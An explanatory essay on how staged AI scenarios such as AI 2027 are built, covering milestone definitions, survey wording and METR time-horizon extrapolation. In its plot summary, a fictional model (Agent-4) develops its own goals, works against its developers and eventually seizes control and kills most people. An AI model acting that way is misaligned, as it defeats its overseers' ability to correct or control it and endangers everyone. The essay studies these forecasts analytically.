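# Staged scenarios from AI assistants to human obsolescence: how they are built and what they assume

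## What staged scenarios are and who writes them

A staged scenario describes the future as a series of stages, each of which makes the next possible or likely. Scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI) usually begin with the assistants people already use and often end in human obsolescence, a state in which human work or judgement no longer adds enough to be worth using. Forecasters, former staff of AI companies, journalists and policy institutes have all written such scenarios. These writers disagree widely about how fast the later stages will follow, and about whether they will follow at all.

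*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, is one of the most detailed accounts. It follows a fictional American company month by month from mid-2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project to write it. The group published its forecasting work alongside the story, so readers can see where most of the dates come from.

### A scenario, a forecast and a plan

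A scenario follows one concrete path, for example one in which a particular company trains a particular model in a particular month and a rival government reacts. A forecast spreads probability over many outcomes, for example a 10% chance that AI automates programming by next year and a 50% chance by 2030. A plan sets out what people ought to do. Readers easily confuse the three because all of them come with dates and can read like stories.

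The AI Futures Project has written a scenario, forecasts and a plan. The scenario is *AI 2027*. Its stated goal was predictive accuracy, and the team said it was not a recommendation. It is based on forecasts, which give probability distributions over the dates at which AI reaches certain levels of ability. The plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, in which the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence until 2040. The plan also includes a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 if the two governments do nothing decisive.

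The title *AI 2027* is easy to misread in this way. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been its modal (single most likely) year at publication, and that its medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the other 43% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median, or halfway point, is 2029, and the forecaster sees a 70% chance that the event comes after 2027.

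Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the team's material as a story, explained the choice of year in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median forecast had slipped from 2027 to 2028 before publication, and other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is roughly a four-in-five chance that events move more slowly.

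The team thinks its scenario will probably not happen on schedule, but says it wrote out one path because vague claims about the future hide the places where people disagree. Deciding what a government does in a given month raises questions that a claim like "AI will transform the economy" does not. The team compares the exercise to the American military's war games over Taiwan. A concrete path also gives critics specific claims to dispute and lets anyone check years later who was right.

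There is some evidence that the method can work. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a blog post, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which anticipated models that reason in written steps, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT. According to Astral Codex Ten, the post also got some things wrong. It expected the chip controls in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, and it predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. This is a good record, but it is one post by one forecaster, singled out after it had done well, and the people who praise it most are his co-authors.

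A scenario that follows a single path also leaves out the alternatives. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, instead presents a set of scenarios for policymakers. CFG does not offer them as predictions. To build them, it chose nine yes-or-no questions. One was whether AI can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold, and another was whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, sign a binding agreement to restrict the most advanced models. The questions allow 512 combinations of answers. CFG's staff discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten types.

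That covers more possibilities, but it doesn't show how likely each one is. CFG left out the combination in which powerful models are free to download and no large-scale misuse follows, because it thought misuse was the more useful case for policymakers to prepare for. It did not consider the omitted combination unlikely.

### Four basic terms

Training compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a pair of numbers. *AI 2027* puts GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, nearly 70 times as much. In its scenario, a fictional company builds datacentres that can train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP.

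Algorithmic progress means finding methods that get more capability from the same compute, or the same capability from less. The AI Futures Project attributes about half of current AI progress to it. Scenario writers are especially interested in this half because AI systems could speed it up by doing research, while new chips and power stations would still take as long to build. If algorithmic progress ran at ten times its normal speed and compute grew as before, overall progress would run at about 5.5 times normal (half of ten plus half of one), which the team rounds to five.

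An AI agent is a system that works through a task of many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Definitions differ on how many steps an agent must handle and how reliably. CFG counts agents as economically useful once they can reliably plan and carry out tasks of more than five steps that are common in low- to average-paying jobs.

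Alignment means giving an AI system the goals its developer intends. A company can write those goals down and train a model on them, but it has no dependable way to inspect the model and confirm that the training worked. A model that behaves well in tests may have absorbed the goals, or it may have learned what testers like to see. Most of the catastrophes in this literature start with a company that cannot tell which of these has happened.

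### The sequence that most accounts share

The stages carry different names from one writer to the next, but the order is fairly stable.

1. An assistant answers questions and follows single instructions, such as turning bullet points into an email.
2. An agent works more like an employee. It takes an assignment over a chat channel, makes substantial changes to a program on its own and reports back.
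3. An automated coder can do all the programming work of a leading AI company. *AI 2027* uses a stricter version, the "superhuman coder", which matches the company's best engineer and is also much faster and cheaper.
4. An automated researcher does the rest of the research job too, including the choice of which experiments are worth running.
5. Superintelligence is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.
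6. Institutions run without human judgement. People may keep their titles in companies, ministries and armies, but AI systems make the decisions.

The middle of this list depends on an idea from Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He favoured building the machine, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building it early.

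The first half of the argument is close to true by definition. The explosion also requires each improvement to speed up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problem. Good's successors divide his single step into smaller stages, from a coder to a researcher to a superintelligence, partly so that they can estimate this one stage at a time.

The move from superintelligence to institutions without human judgement is a different kind of step. However capable AI becomes, this happens only if people hand over decisions or lose the power to refuse, so a writer has to explain politics and habit as well as software.

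### The plot of AI 2027

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the American field. In mid-2025 AI agents reach the public as unreliable personal assistants, while coding agents start to save programmers hours of work. OpenBrain builds the largest datacentres in the world and trains a model called Agent-1 to help with AI research. By early 2026 the company has a "progress multiplier" of 1.5, meaning it makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. Late in 2026 AI takes some jobs, and the market for junior programmers is in turmoil.

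In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress, and in February China steals Agent-2. In March OpenBrain develops Agent-3, a superhuman coder, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By June most of the company's staff have nothing useful to add, and in July OpenBrain releases a cheaper version to the public. By September Agent-4 does AI research better than any human, but it has acquired its own goals and works against its developers. Researchers find warning signs, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4. This decision is the branch point, where a human choice determines which path events take.

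In the race ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, wins the trust of officials and directs a vast build-up of robots and factories in 2028. In 2029 people realise that they are obsolete, and in mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the United States pools its computing power, brings in outside researchers and switches to models whose reasoning people can read. This leads to a superintelligence that obeys a small committee, and the committee happens to use its power largely well.

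The team is less confident about the story from 2027 onward. Up to the end of 2026, the story mostly extends straight-line trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027, AI speeds up its own development, and the team thought that year's events could plausibly unfold up to about five times slower or faster.

Obsolescence also reaches different people at different times. OpenBrain's programmers lose their coding work in March 2027 and most of its other staff lose theirs by June, while the general public notices only in 2029. By then humans have long since lost control. In the story, December 2027 is probably the last month when they have a plausible chance of keeping it.

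### The other main accounts

*AI 2027* is meant as a prediction, but several similar works mix prediction with advice. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, and the journalist Kelsey Piper started a blog called *Planned Obsolescence*. Cotra wrote in *What we're doing here* that its purpose was to think ahead to a possible future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. Another post, *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, argues that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000 times and might reach vastly superhuman systems in under a year. *Is it time for a pause?* recommends stopping before training a model powerful enough to "obsolete humans entirely".

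A workforce 100,000 times larger can speed up research by a much smaller factor. In *AI 2027*, the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed, but they speed up algorithmic progress only fourfold, because coding is just one part of research and the other parts limit the overall pace. Much of the disagreement about speed in this literature is about how severe such bottlenecks are.

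In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, extended the trends in compute and algorithms to argue that AI could do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. He also urged the United States to treat this as a national security issue. *AI 2040* is a recommendation, though the team considers its path plausible enough to aim for.

Other writers doubt that the path to obsolescence has to include an intelligence explosion. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and co-authors warned of "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence bit by bit as machines outcompete them in one role after another. This process could still reach the last stage, human obsolescence, without a sudden leap in capability or any plotting by the machines.

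Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote the best-known rebuttal, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, with people still in charge. One of their examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals, because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This is a good reason to doubt that test scores predict performance at work, but it is weaker evidence about agents that can notice and repair their own mistakes, because Epic's tool was a narrow statistical model.

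Slower scenarios, such as one in CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, fall between the fast scenarios and the rebuttal. In the CFG scenario, companies need years to fit AI into complicated business processes, and investors lose patience before the promised transformation arrives. It starts from the same assistants and agents as *AI 2027* but makes different assumptions about customers and investors.

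### How a scenario gets built

The AI Futures Project wrote its story forward from the present, one period at a time, then scrapped the draft and began again. A writer who works this way still has to choose an end point first. "Obsolete" can describe a programmer without a job or a voter without influence, and the choice determines which stages the story needs. The writer then dates the first major milestone, usually the automated coder, and estimates how quickly each later stage follows the one before.

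Up to that point, the story can stay inside an AI company. Next, the writer has to show how the company's systems spread through the economy, where firms have budgets, regulators and habits. The writer then has to explain how people stop making the decisions, since they might keep making them long after a machine could do it better. Companies and governments will react along the way, so the writer also has to include their choices and decide where the path could fork. Only a finished path can be given an overall probability, which will be lower than that of any single step. As the story's dates pass, anyone can compare it with events.

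## Choosing the end point and the stages

Writers use "obsolescence" for at least four different states of the world:

1. AI can do every task better than any person.
2. Human labour is no longer worth hiring.
3. Humans no longer make the important decisions.
4. Humans could not take those decisions back.

Each of these end points can happen without the next, and some can arrive out of order, so a writer has to pick one and build the stages towards it.

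### Four kinds of obsolescence

AI could outperform people at a job without costing anyone that job. A hospital with software that reads scans better than any radiologist might still employ radiologists for years, because the law requires a doctor's signature and someone has to answer for mistakes. In *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026), all at Microsoft Research, see a milder version of this at most organisations today. They expect most firms to keep AI agents in advisory roles until there are routine ways to inspect what an agent did and to settle who is liable when it goes wrong.

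A scenario can also have people lose their jobs but keep their authority. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the path that the AI Futures Project recommends, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo about the plan. The economy roughly doubles every year, yet the whole process stays reversible and governments still control its pace. The other 92% aren't necessarily unemployable, since people in a very rich society may simply stop working.

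Handing over a decision is different from losing it permanently. Rothschild and colleagues imagine a shopping agent that anticipates what a household needs, negotiates the price and makes the purchase. The household no longer makes those decisions, but it can cancel the service next week. A ministry that let software set its budget for twenty years would find cancelling much harder, because the officials who knew how to do the work would have retired. Warnings about "gradual disempowerment" are mainly about human influence shrinking until nobody can restore it.

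War could change the order of the stages. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the American military's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez in an interview that competition could push armed forces to take people out of decisions even if they would rather not. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, worried about rivals whose machines make worse decisions but make them faster. People would then hand decisions to systems that are worse at making them, long before AI can do every task better than humans. *AI 2027* also has an unusual order, in which most people learn that they are obsolete only after humans have permanently lost control.

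Cotra named one of these end points the "obsolescence regime". In this future, which her blog Planned Obsolescence set out to examine, AI makes all the most important decisions, however many people still have jobs. The blog also uses "obsolete" to refer to a model's abilities. Cotra and Piper urge companies to pause before training a model that could make humans obsolete, and such a model would have that ability before anyone let it make decisions. A pause has to be based on ability, because by the time AI is making the decisions, the dangerous model has already been trained. Planned Obsolescence concedes that the difficulty is "identifying when we might be at the brink".

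### How wording moves the date

The choice of end point can move a forecast by decades. In autumn 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task, assuming that science continued without disruption. The combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, the combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

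Taken literally, the answers are inconsistent, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every occupation. Slow adoption by employers can't explain the 69-year gap, because "automatable" refers to what machines could do, whether or not anyone installs them. Perhaps people think of judges, nannies and priests when asked about "all occupations", but think of "every task" only in the abstract.

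In the year since the previous survey, the halfway date had also moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Some of the change may come from the sample, which had grown from 738 people and now covered six publication venues instead of two. Even so, neither date deserves much weight as a prediction. Scenario writers and their critics can cite the same survey for dates as far apart as 2047 and 2116.

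A date can also mislead when the condition attached to it is left out. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, arrives this century. If it does, her median date is 2060. She therefore sees only about a 30% chance of AGI by 2060 (half of 60%), although a headline might give 2060 as her forecast.

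People can also misread a forecast because of how the question was worded. LEAP, a panel of AI experts, answered a question about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* noticed that the institute's report gave the results as the probability of each scenario, rather than the probability that each scenario would be the best match to reality. The second claim is weaker, because the best match may still be a poor one. The institute said it would correct this.

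The same reader suspected that the numbers weren't probabilities. The question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030. A forecaster who was certain that 60% would choose the moderate scenario would answer 60%, even though she had no doubt about which scenario the panel would choose most often.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours about confusion over the term AGI on a panel at the DealBook conference in New York. The moderator defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do, and seven or eight of about ten panellists thought it more likely than not by 2030. Eight then said that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra asked some of them how both could be true, they retreated from the definition and said that AGI had more or less arrived already. She thinks that people who believe they have already seen AGI, and have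 seen little change, conclude that AGI doesn't change much.

OpenAI's definition of AGI falls between the moderator's and the panellists'. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) gives it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. Under this definition, people could still do a great deal of work better than AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, deals with the problem by avoiding the term. His *The Adolescence of Technology* begins by specifying exactly what level of AI he means, repeating his earlier definition of "powerful AI". Scenario writers would benefit from doing the same.

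### Ways of dividing the path

*AI 2027* divides the path by the jobs that machines take over inside an AI company, starting with programming. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a revised set of milestones from the AI Futures Project. One is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which a company has reached, roughly, if it would rather rely only on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Another is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

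The SAR milestone compares an all-AI team with an all-human team that has no AI, so a company could pass it while its human researchers were still useful alongside the machines. In The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, Cotra credits the idea of TED-AI to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt and limits "virtually all tasks" to those a person can do remotely from a computer. She expects such systems to automate physical work afterwards, perhaps within a year or two, by directing people to build robots for them. A writer whose end point is "AI can do every task better" therefore needs a further stage after TED-AI.

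OpenAI has used two schemes. The first, which became public in 2024, has five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. The second has two narrower targets. One is an "automated research intern" that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached this target. The other is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

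*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, grades AI systems by comparing their performance with that of skilled adults. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system reaches at least the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" system at least the 99th. The paper grades narrow and general systems separately, so a chess program can be superhuman as a narrow system while a chatbot gets the lowest grade as a general one.

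Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers how they pictured the path. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and non-profits. Seventeen described a progression from coding help towards independent research, which the study sorts into three stages:

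1. In the speedup stage, AI makes researchers faster, but human oversight limits the pace.
2. In the collaboration stage, AI handles parts of a project on its own while people set the direction.
3. In the full-loop stage, AI runs complete research cycles without people.

This is useful evidence that the sequence in *AI 2027* is not one team's invention, but the sample is biased in its favour. The study recruited some participants by searching for papers on terms such as "recursive self-improvement", and others through personal contacts. It also found that researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

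The boundary between the early stages is unclear even in the interviews. The study illustrates the speedup stage by quoting a participant who expected tools that would make coding five times faster, and the collaboration stage by quoting the same participant's description of tools that would make it three to five times faster.

The stages can also describe how organisations use AI rather than what it can do. Rothschild and colleagues call theirs augmentation, automation and reconstruction. A teacher who uses AI to draft a lesson plan is at the augmentation stage. Once AI writes the plans and assessments and helps with the grading, the school has reached automation. Reconstruction means reorganising the teaching, for example around a continuous loop of lessons and tests that adapts to each pupil. *The Intelligence Curse*, an online essay, divides the stages by staff rank. In its "pyramid replacement",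 AI replaces an organisation's staff from the bottom up.

### What makes a good milestone

A good milestone is observable, has a fixed place in the sequence, and helps cause the next one. None of these schemes does well on all three criteria.

Field and colleagues asked participants what they would watch for, and coding came up most often. One professor suggested a system that could write 10,000 lines of correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI. Others pointed to the length of tasks AI can complete on its own. One researcher said "you can put it on a calendar" if that length keeps growing exponentially.

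However, a participant from a non-profit warned that the more concrete a threshold is, the less it has to do with the danger it stands for. A system could write the 10,000 lines and still be unable to choose a worthwhile experiment. SAR is close to what forecasters care about but hard to measure. Nobody will see a company choose between firing every researcher and switching off every AI, so forecasters have to infer the answer from other measurements, which outsiders may not have. Of the 20 participants with a clear view, half expected companies to keep models in-house if they can do AI research.

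A fixed order is also hard to guarantee. Putting the coder before the researcher assumes that carrying out experiments is easier for AI than deciding which ones to run. Fifteen of the 25 participants drew this distinction, often expecting ideas to be the harder part. Two of them thought that AI could produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. A doctoral student said this might be because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are very valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. A researcher at a leading company disagreed, and thought that a model that was really good at coding would already be nearly good enough for AI research. If so, the two milestones could arrive almost together, and a scenario with a long gap between them would be wrong.

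The coder and researcher milestones show most clearly how one stage helps produce the next. Automated programmers speed up the work that produces automated researchers, and those researchers can then build systems for other fields. DeepMind's percentiles are useful for tracking progress, but a system's reaching the 90th percentile does not in itself help produce one at the 99th. OpenAI's first levels have the same weakness, since a chatbot does not build the reasoner at the next level.

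In the Microsoft scheme, an earlier stage can delay the next. Rothschild and colleagues say that firms that automate their existing routines build up commitments to old systems, which makes a later redesign more expensive. They expect reconstruction when a competitor without those commitments, or a group of firms acting together, shows that it works. This is plausible, but the push comes from outside the firm, so a scenario that uses these stages has to include that competitor or group.

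### Uneven ability

AI systems can have far more uneven skills than people do. It makes sense to talk about a person's level because people who are good at one kind of mental work are often fairly good at others. But suppose an AI system codes better than 99% of professionals and chooses experiments better than only 10% of them. Its average, around the 55th percentile, describes neither skill. The system has reached a late stage in coding but hasn't passed an early one in research.

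This may get worse as AI is used for more than chat. In a post by the research organisation Epoch AI, Ege Erdil argues for longer timelines than many of his peers, and a forum reader's summary gives Moravec's paradox as one of his reasons. The paradox is that tasks that are easy for people, such as moving around a cluttered room, are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Erdil expects it to matter a great deal once companies try to use AI agents widely. Cotra is more optimistic about physical work because robotics now benefits from the same large models and datasets as language.

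One way to handle AI's uneven abilities is to set a strict end point that AI reaches only when its weakest skill is good enough, as in the AI Impacts question about "every possible task". This definition is clear, but AI may not meet it until long after it has transformed everything except a few difficult tasks. Another way is to rate narrow and general ability in separate columns, as DeepMind does. These columns record the unevenness, but they don't show when a collection of narrow strengths is enough to change events.

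SAR combines all research skills into one comparison, so an automated team could be worse than people at some parts of research and still win if it were much faster at the rest. This suits a scenario about how quickly the company makes progress, but it works less well for one about authority. A system could win on speed and still have a weakness, such as poor judgement about risk, that makes it unwise to leave it in charge.

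A writer can also drop the single threshold and report AI's share of the work, as Anthropic does when it estimates how much of its research work Claude leads. One participant in the interview study thought this was closer to reality. He objected to the "all or nothing" view, in which automated research is absent until the day it arrives, and expected a gradual change that people could watch happening. He may be right about the process, but a scenario still needs dates for its chapters, and a writer can't tell from a share of 26% or 60% when a company's staff stop mattering.

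### Placing the systems of late 2026

Two of these schemes place the AI systems of late 2026 at very different points. Lifland and colleagues start from an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speedup of 1.7 times from AI alone, and calculate that AI progress is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

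On their scale, the systems have not reached SAR, which they forecast for 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Their model also suggests how uneven the systems might be. In the typical model run among those that match METR's estimate, AI chooses experiments about as well as a median human researcher in September 2026. This inference comes from a model that had just failed a test. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 times by November at under 4%.

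Rothschild and colleagues, who revised their article two weeks after that update, place most use of AI in augmentation, the first of their three stages. People ask AI to draft emails and summarise documents, then carry on with the same approvals and meetings. The main exception is coding, where some teams are starting to reorganise around agents. This is the authors' own reading, and they don't give figures for how many organisations are at each stage.

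The two accounts are compatible because METR's estimate is about one company that builds AI and has strong reasons to adopt it quickly, while the Microsoft authors describe organisations in general. METR's estimate is better evidence for a scenario that ends when machines outperform researchers. A scenario that ends when nobody hires people any more needs evidence about offices that still use AI for tasks like drafting emails.

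## Dating the first milestone

Scenario writers have more data for dating the automated coder than for dating any later milestone, because forecasters' comparable measurements go back further for programming than for any other skill. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on METR's time horizon, which measures an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete.

To turn a time horizon into a date, a forecaster needs to know how long a task AI can manage now, how quickly that length is growing, and how long a task an automated coder would have to manage. METR has measured the current length and its growth. Nobody has measured the required length. One of the two main forecasters behind *AI 2027* puts it at six weeks of human work, and the other puts it at ten years.

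### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It first timed people with relevant expertise on tasks from RE-Bench (research engineering problems), HCAST (a broader set, mostly software) and 66 shorter tasks. An AI then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures.

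The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is 50%), and b controls how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which p is 80%. METR found that the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a b of about 0.86. An AI with a 50% horizon of five hours would then complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 25-hour tasks.

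All of these lengths are the times humans need for the tasks. An AI with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in twenty minutes, and the horizon doesn't measure how long it can work unattended. The lengths also depend on which humans are timed. *BRIDGE* (2026) points out that METR's timings for its original 170 tasks came from people who knew the field but had no context for the particular task. An engineer who already knew the code would usually finish sooner, so the same AI would have a shorter horizon if METR used her times.

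The estimates are also imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note on the measure's limits, a METR researcher (2026) admitted to having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. One reason is a shortage of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. Their topics were public, so a company could train for them, even by accident. A reader replied that the case for exponential growth rests on six years of data and on similar trends in other datasets. This is a good defence of the long-run trend but a weaker one of the current slope, which forecasters have to estimate from a few recent models.

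The projected date depends heavily on that slope. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, the 50% horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

Some of the acceleration may come from the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. They found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the human time rises from about 2 minutes to 30. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed much of this easier range in 2023 and 2024, just before the *AI 2027* team picked its doubling time.

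### Extending the line

The simplest way to date the automated coder is to extend METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches a chosen length. In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to be "at least 16 hours". If an automated coder needs a horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow from 16 hours by a factor of 125, which takes about seven doublings.

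Seven doublings take 49 months at the long-run rate of about seven months each, or 28 months at four months each. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives roughly the faster rate for the period since companies scaled up reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. A forecaster who wants more reliable work can start from the 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, which adds more than two doublings.

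| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Doublings | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50%) | 1 work-year | 7.0 | September 2028 | June 2030 |
| 3 h 06 min (80%) | 1 work-year | 9.3 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| 3 h 06 min (80%) | 3 work-years | 10.9 | January 2030 | September 2032 |

Tripling the required length adds only about six months at the faster rate, because tripling is just over one and a half doublings. The main attraction of exponential extrapolation is that a forecaster can be badly wrong about the required length and still get a similar date. An error in the doubling time matters more, because it applies to every doubling.

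However, the starting point in the first row is at the limit of what METR can measure. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), so the fitted curve is weak evidence about longer work. The choice of statistical method now also has a visible effect on the estimates. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR describes a correction that cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

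*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on coding agents and the software business, also extends the trend to 2,000 hours, leaving out every model above 16 hours. Its error bands are too narrow because they reflect differences between models but not the uncertainty in METR's tasks. The paper describes its dates as an extrapolation that assumes the trend continues, and the same applies to the dates in the table above.

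### The first method behind AI 2027

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) started with the same kind of extrapolation to forecast when a company would reach the superhuman coder milestone. The company would have to be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent completing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

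They began with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between 7 months for 2019–2025, 3.5 months for 2024 onward and 2.5 months on a separate coding benchmark.

Nikola Jurkovic and Eli Lifland disagreed about the time horizon an AI would need to reach the milestone. Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough. Lifland's estimate was ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. He thought an AI would need to handle real projects that take the best engineers about six months, but he set a much higher bar on METR's scale because its tasks are easier than real work and the people METR timed were slower than the best engineers.

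Jurkovic's month and a half is about 250 working hours, or 1,000 times the starting horizon. Reaching it takes ten doublings, or 45 months at a constant rate, which gives a date at the end of 2028. Lifland's ten years is 20,000 working hours and takes just over 16 doublings, which gives a date in spring 2031. Both forecasters then added about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies have better models internally than the ones METR tests.

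These dates are later than the story's March 2027, but two further assumptions bring them forward. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. On that path, Lifland's 16 doublings take about 37 months instead of 73. Both also assumed that AI would speed up AI research before the superhuman coder arrived, which shortens every path.

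The assumed research speedup has a large effect on the date. With Lifland's middle settings, the published model reached a superhuman coder in January 2027 if doublings got faster and in September 2028 if they did not. Without AI's help in research, the same settings give about mid-2028 and mid-2031. METR's trend alone does not produce a superhuman coder in 2027 on these settings, so the date in the story depends on how much AI is assumed to speed up its developers' research.

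### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on a second method, which he thought dealt more openly with the differences between tests and jobs. It forecasts when AI will reach the top of a benchmark, then lists the abilities the benchmark leaves out and estimates how long AI will take to gain each one.

The benchmark was RE-Bench. Its problems resemble the everyday work of engineers at AI companies, such as making a training program run faster, and an AI can keep improving its score instead of passing or failing. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6 when it could make several attempts and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human, and fitted an S-shaped curve that reached that score in 2026.

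They then estimated the gaps in months of progress at the 2024 rate. A pair of professional forecasters made their own estimates.

| What the benchmark leaves out | Lifland | Jurkovic | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large and complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
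| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Greater speed and lower cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

METR's trend is still the largest item in Lifland's column. He expected an AI that saturated RE-Bench to have an 80% horizon of about 2.5 hours. The middle of his range for the next step was about 90 hours, which is roughly five doublings more. At three months per doubling, that would take 15 months. The simulation, which also allows for much slower cases, gives 18 months.

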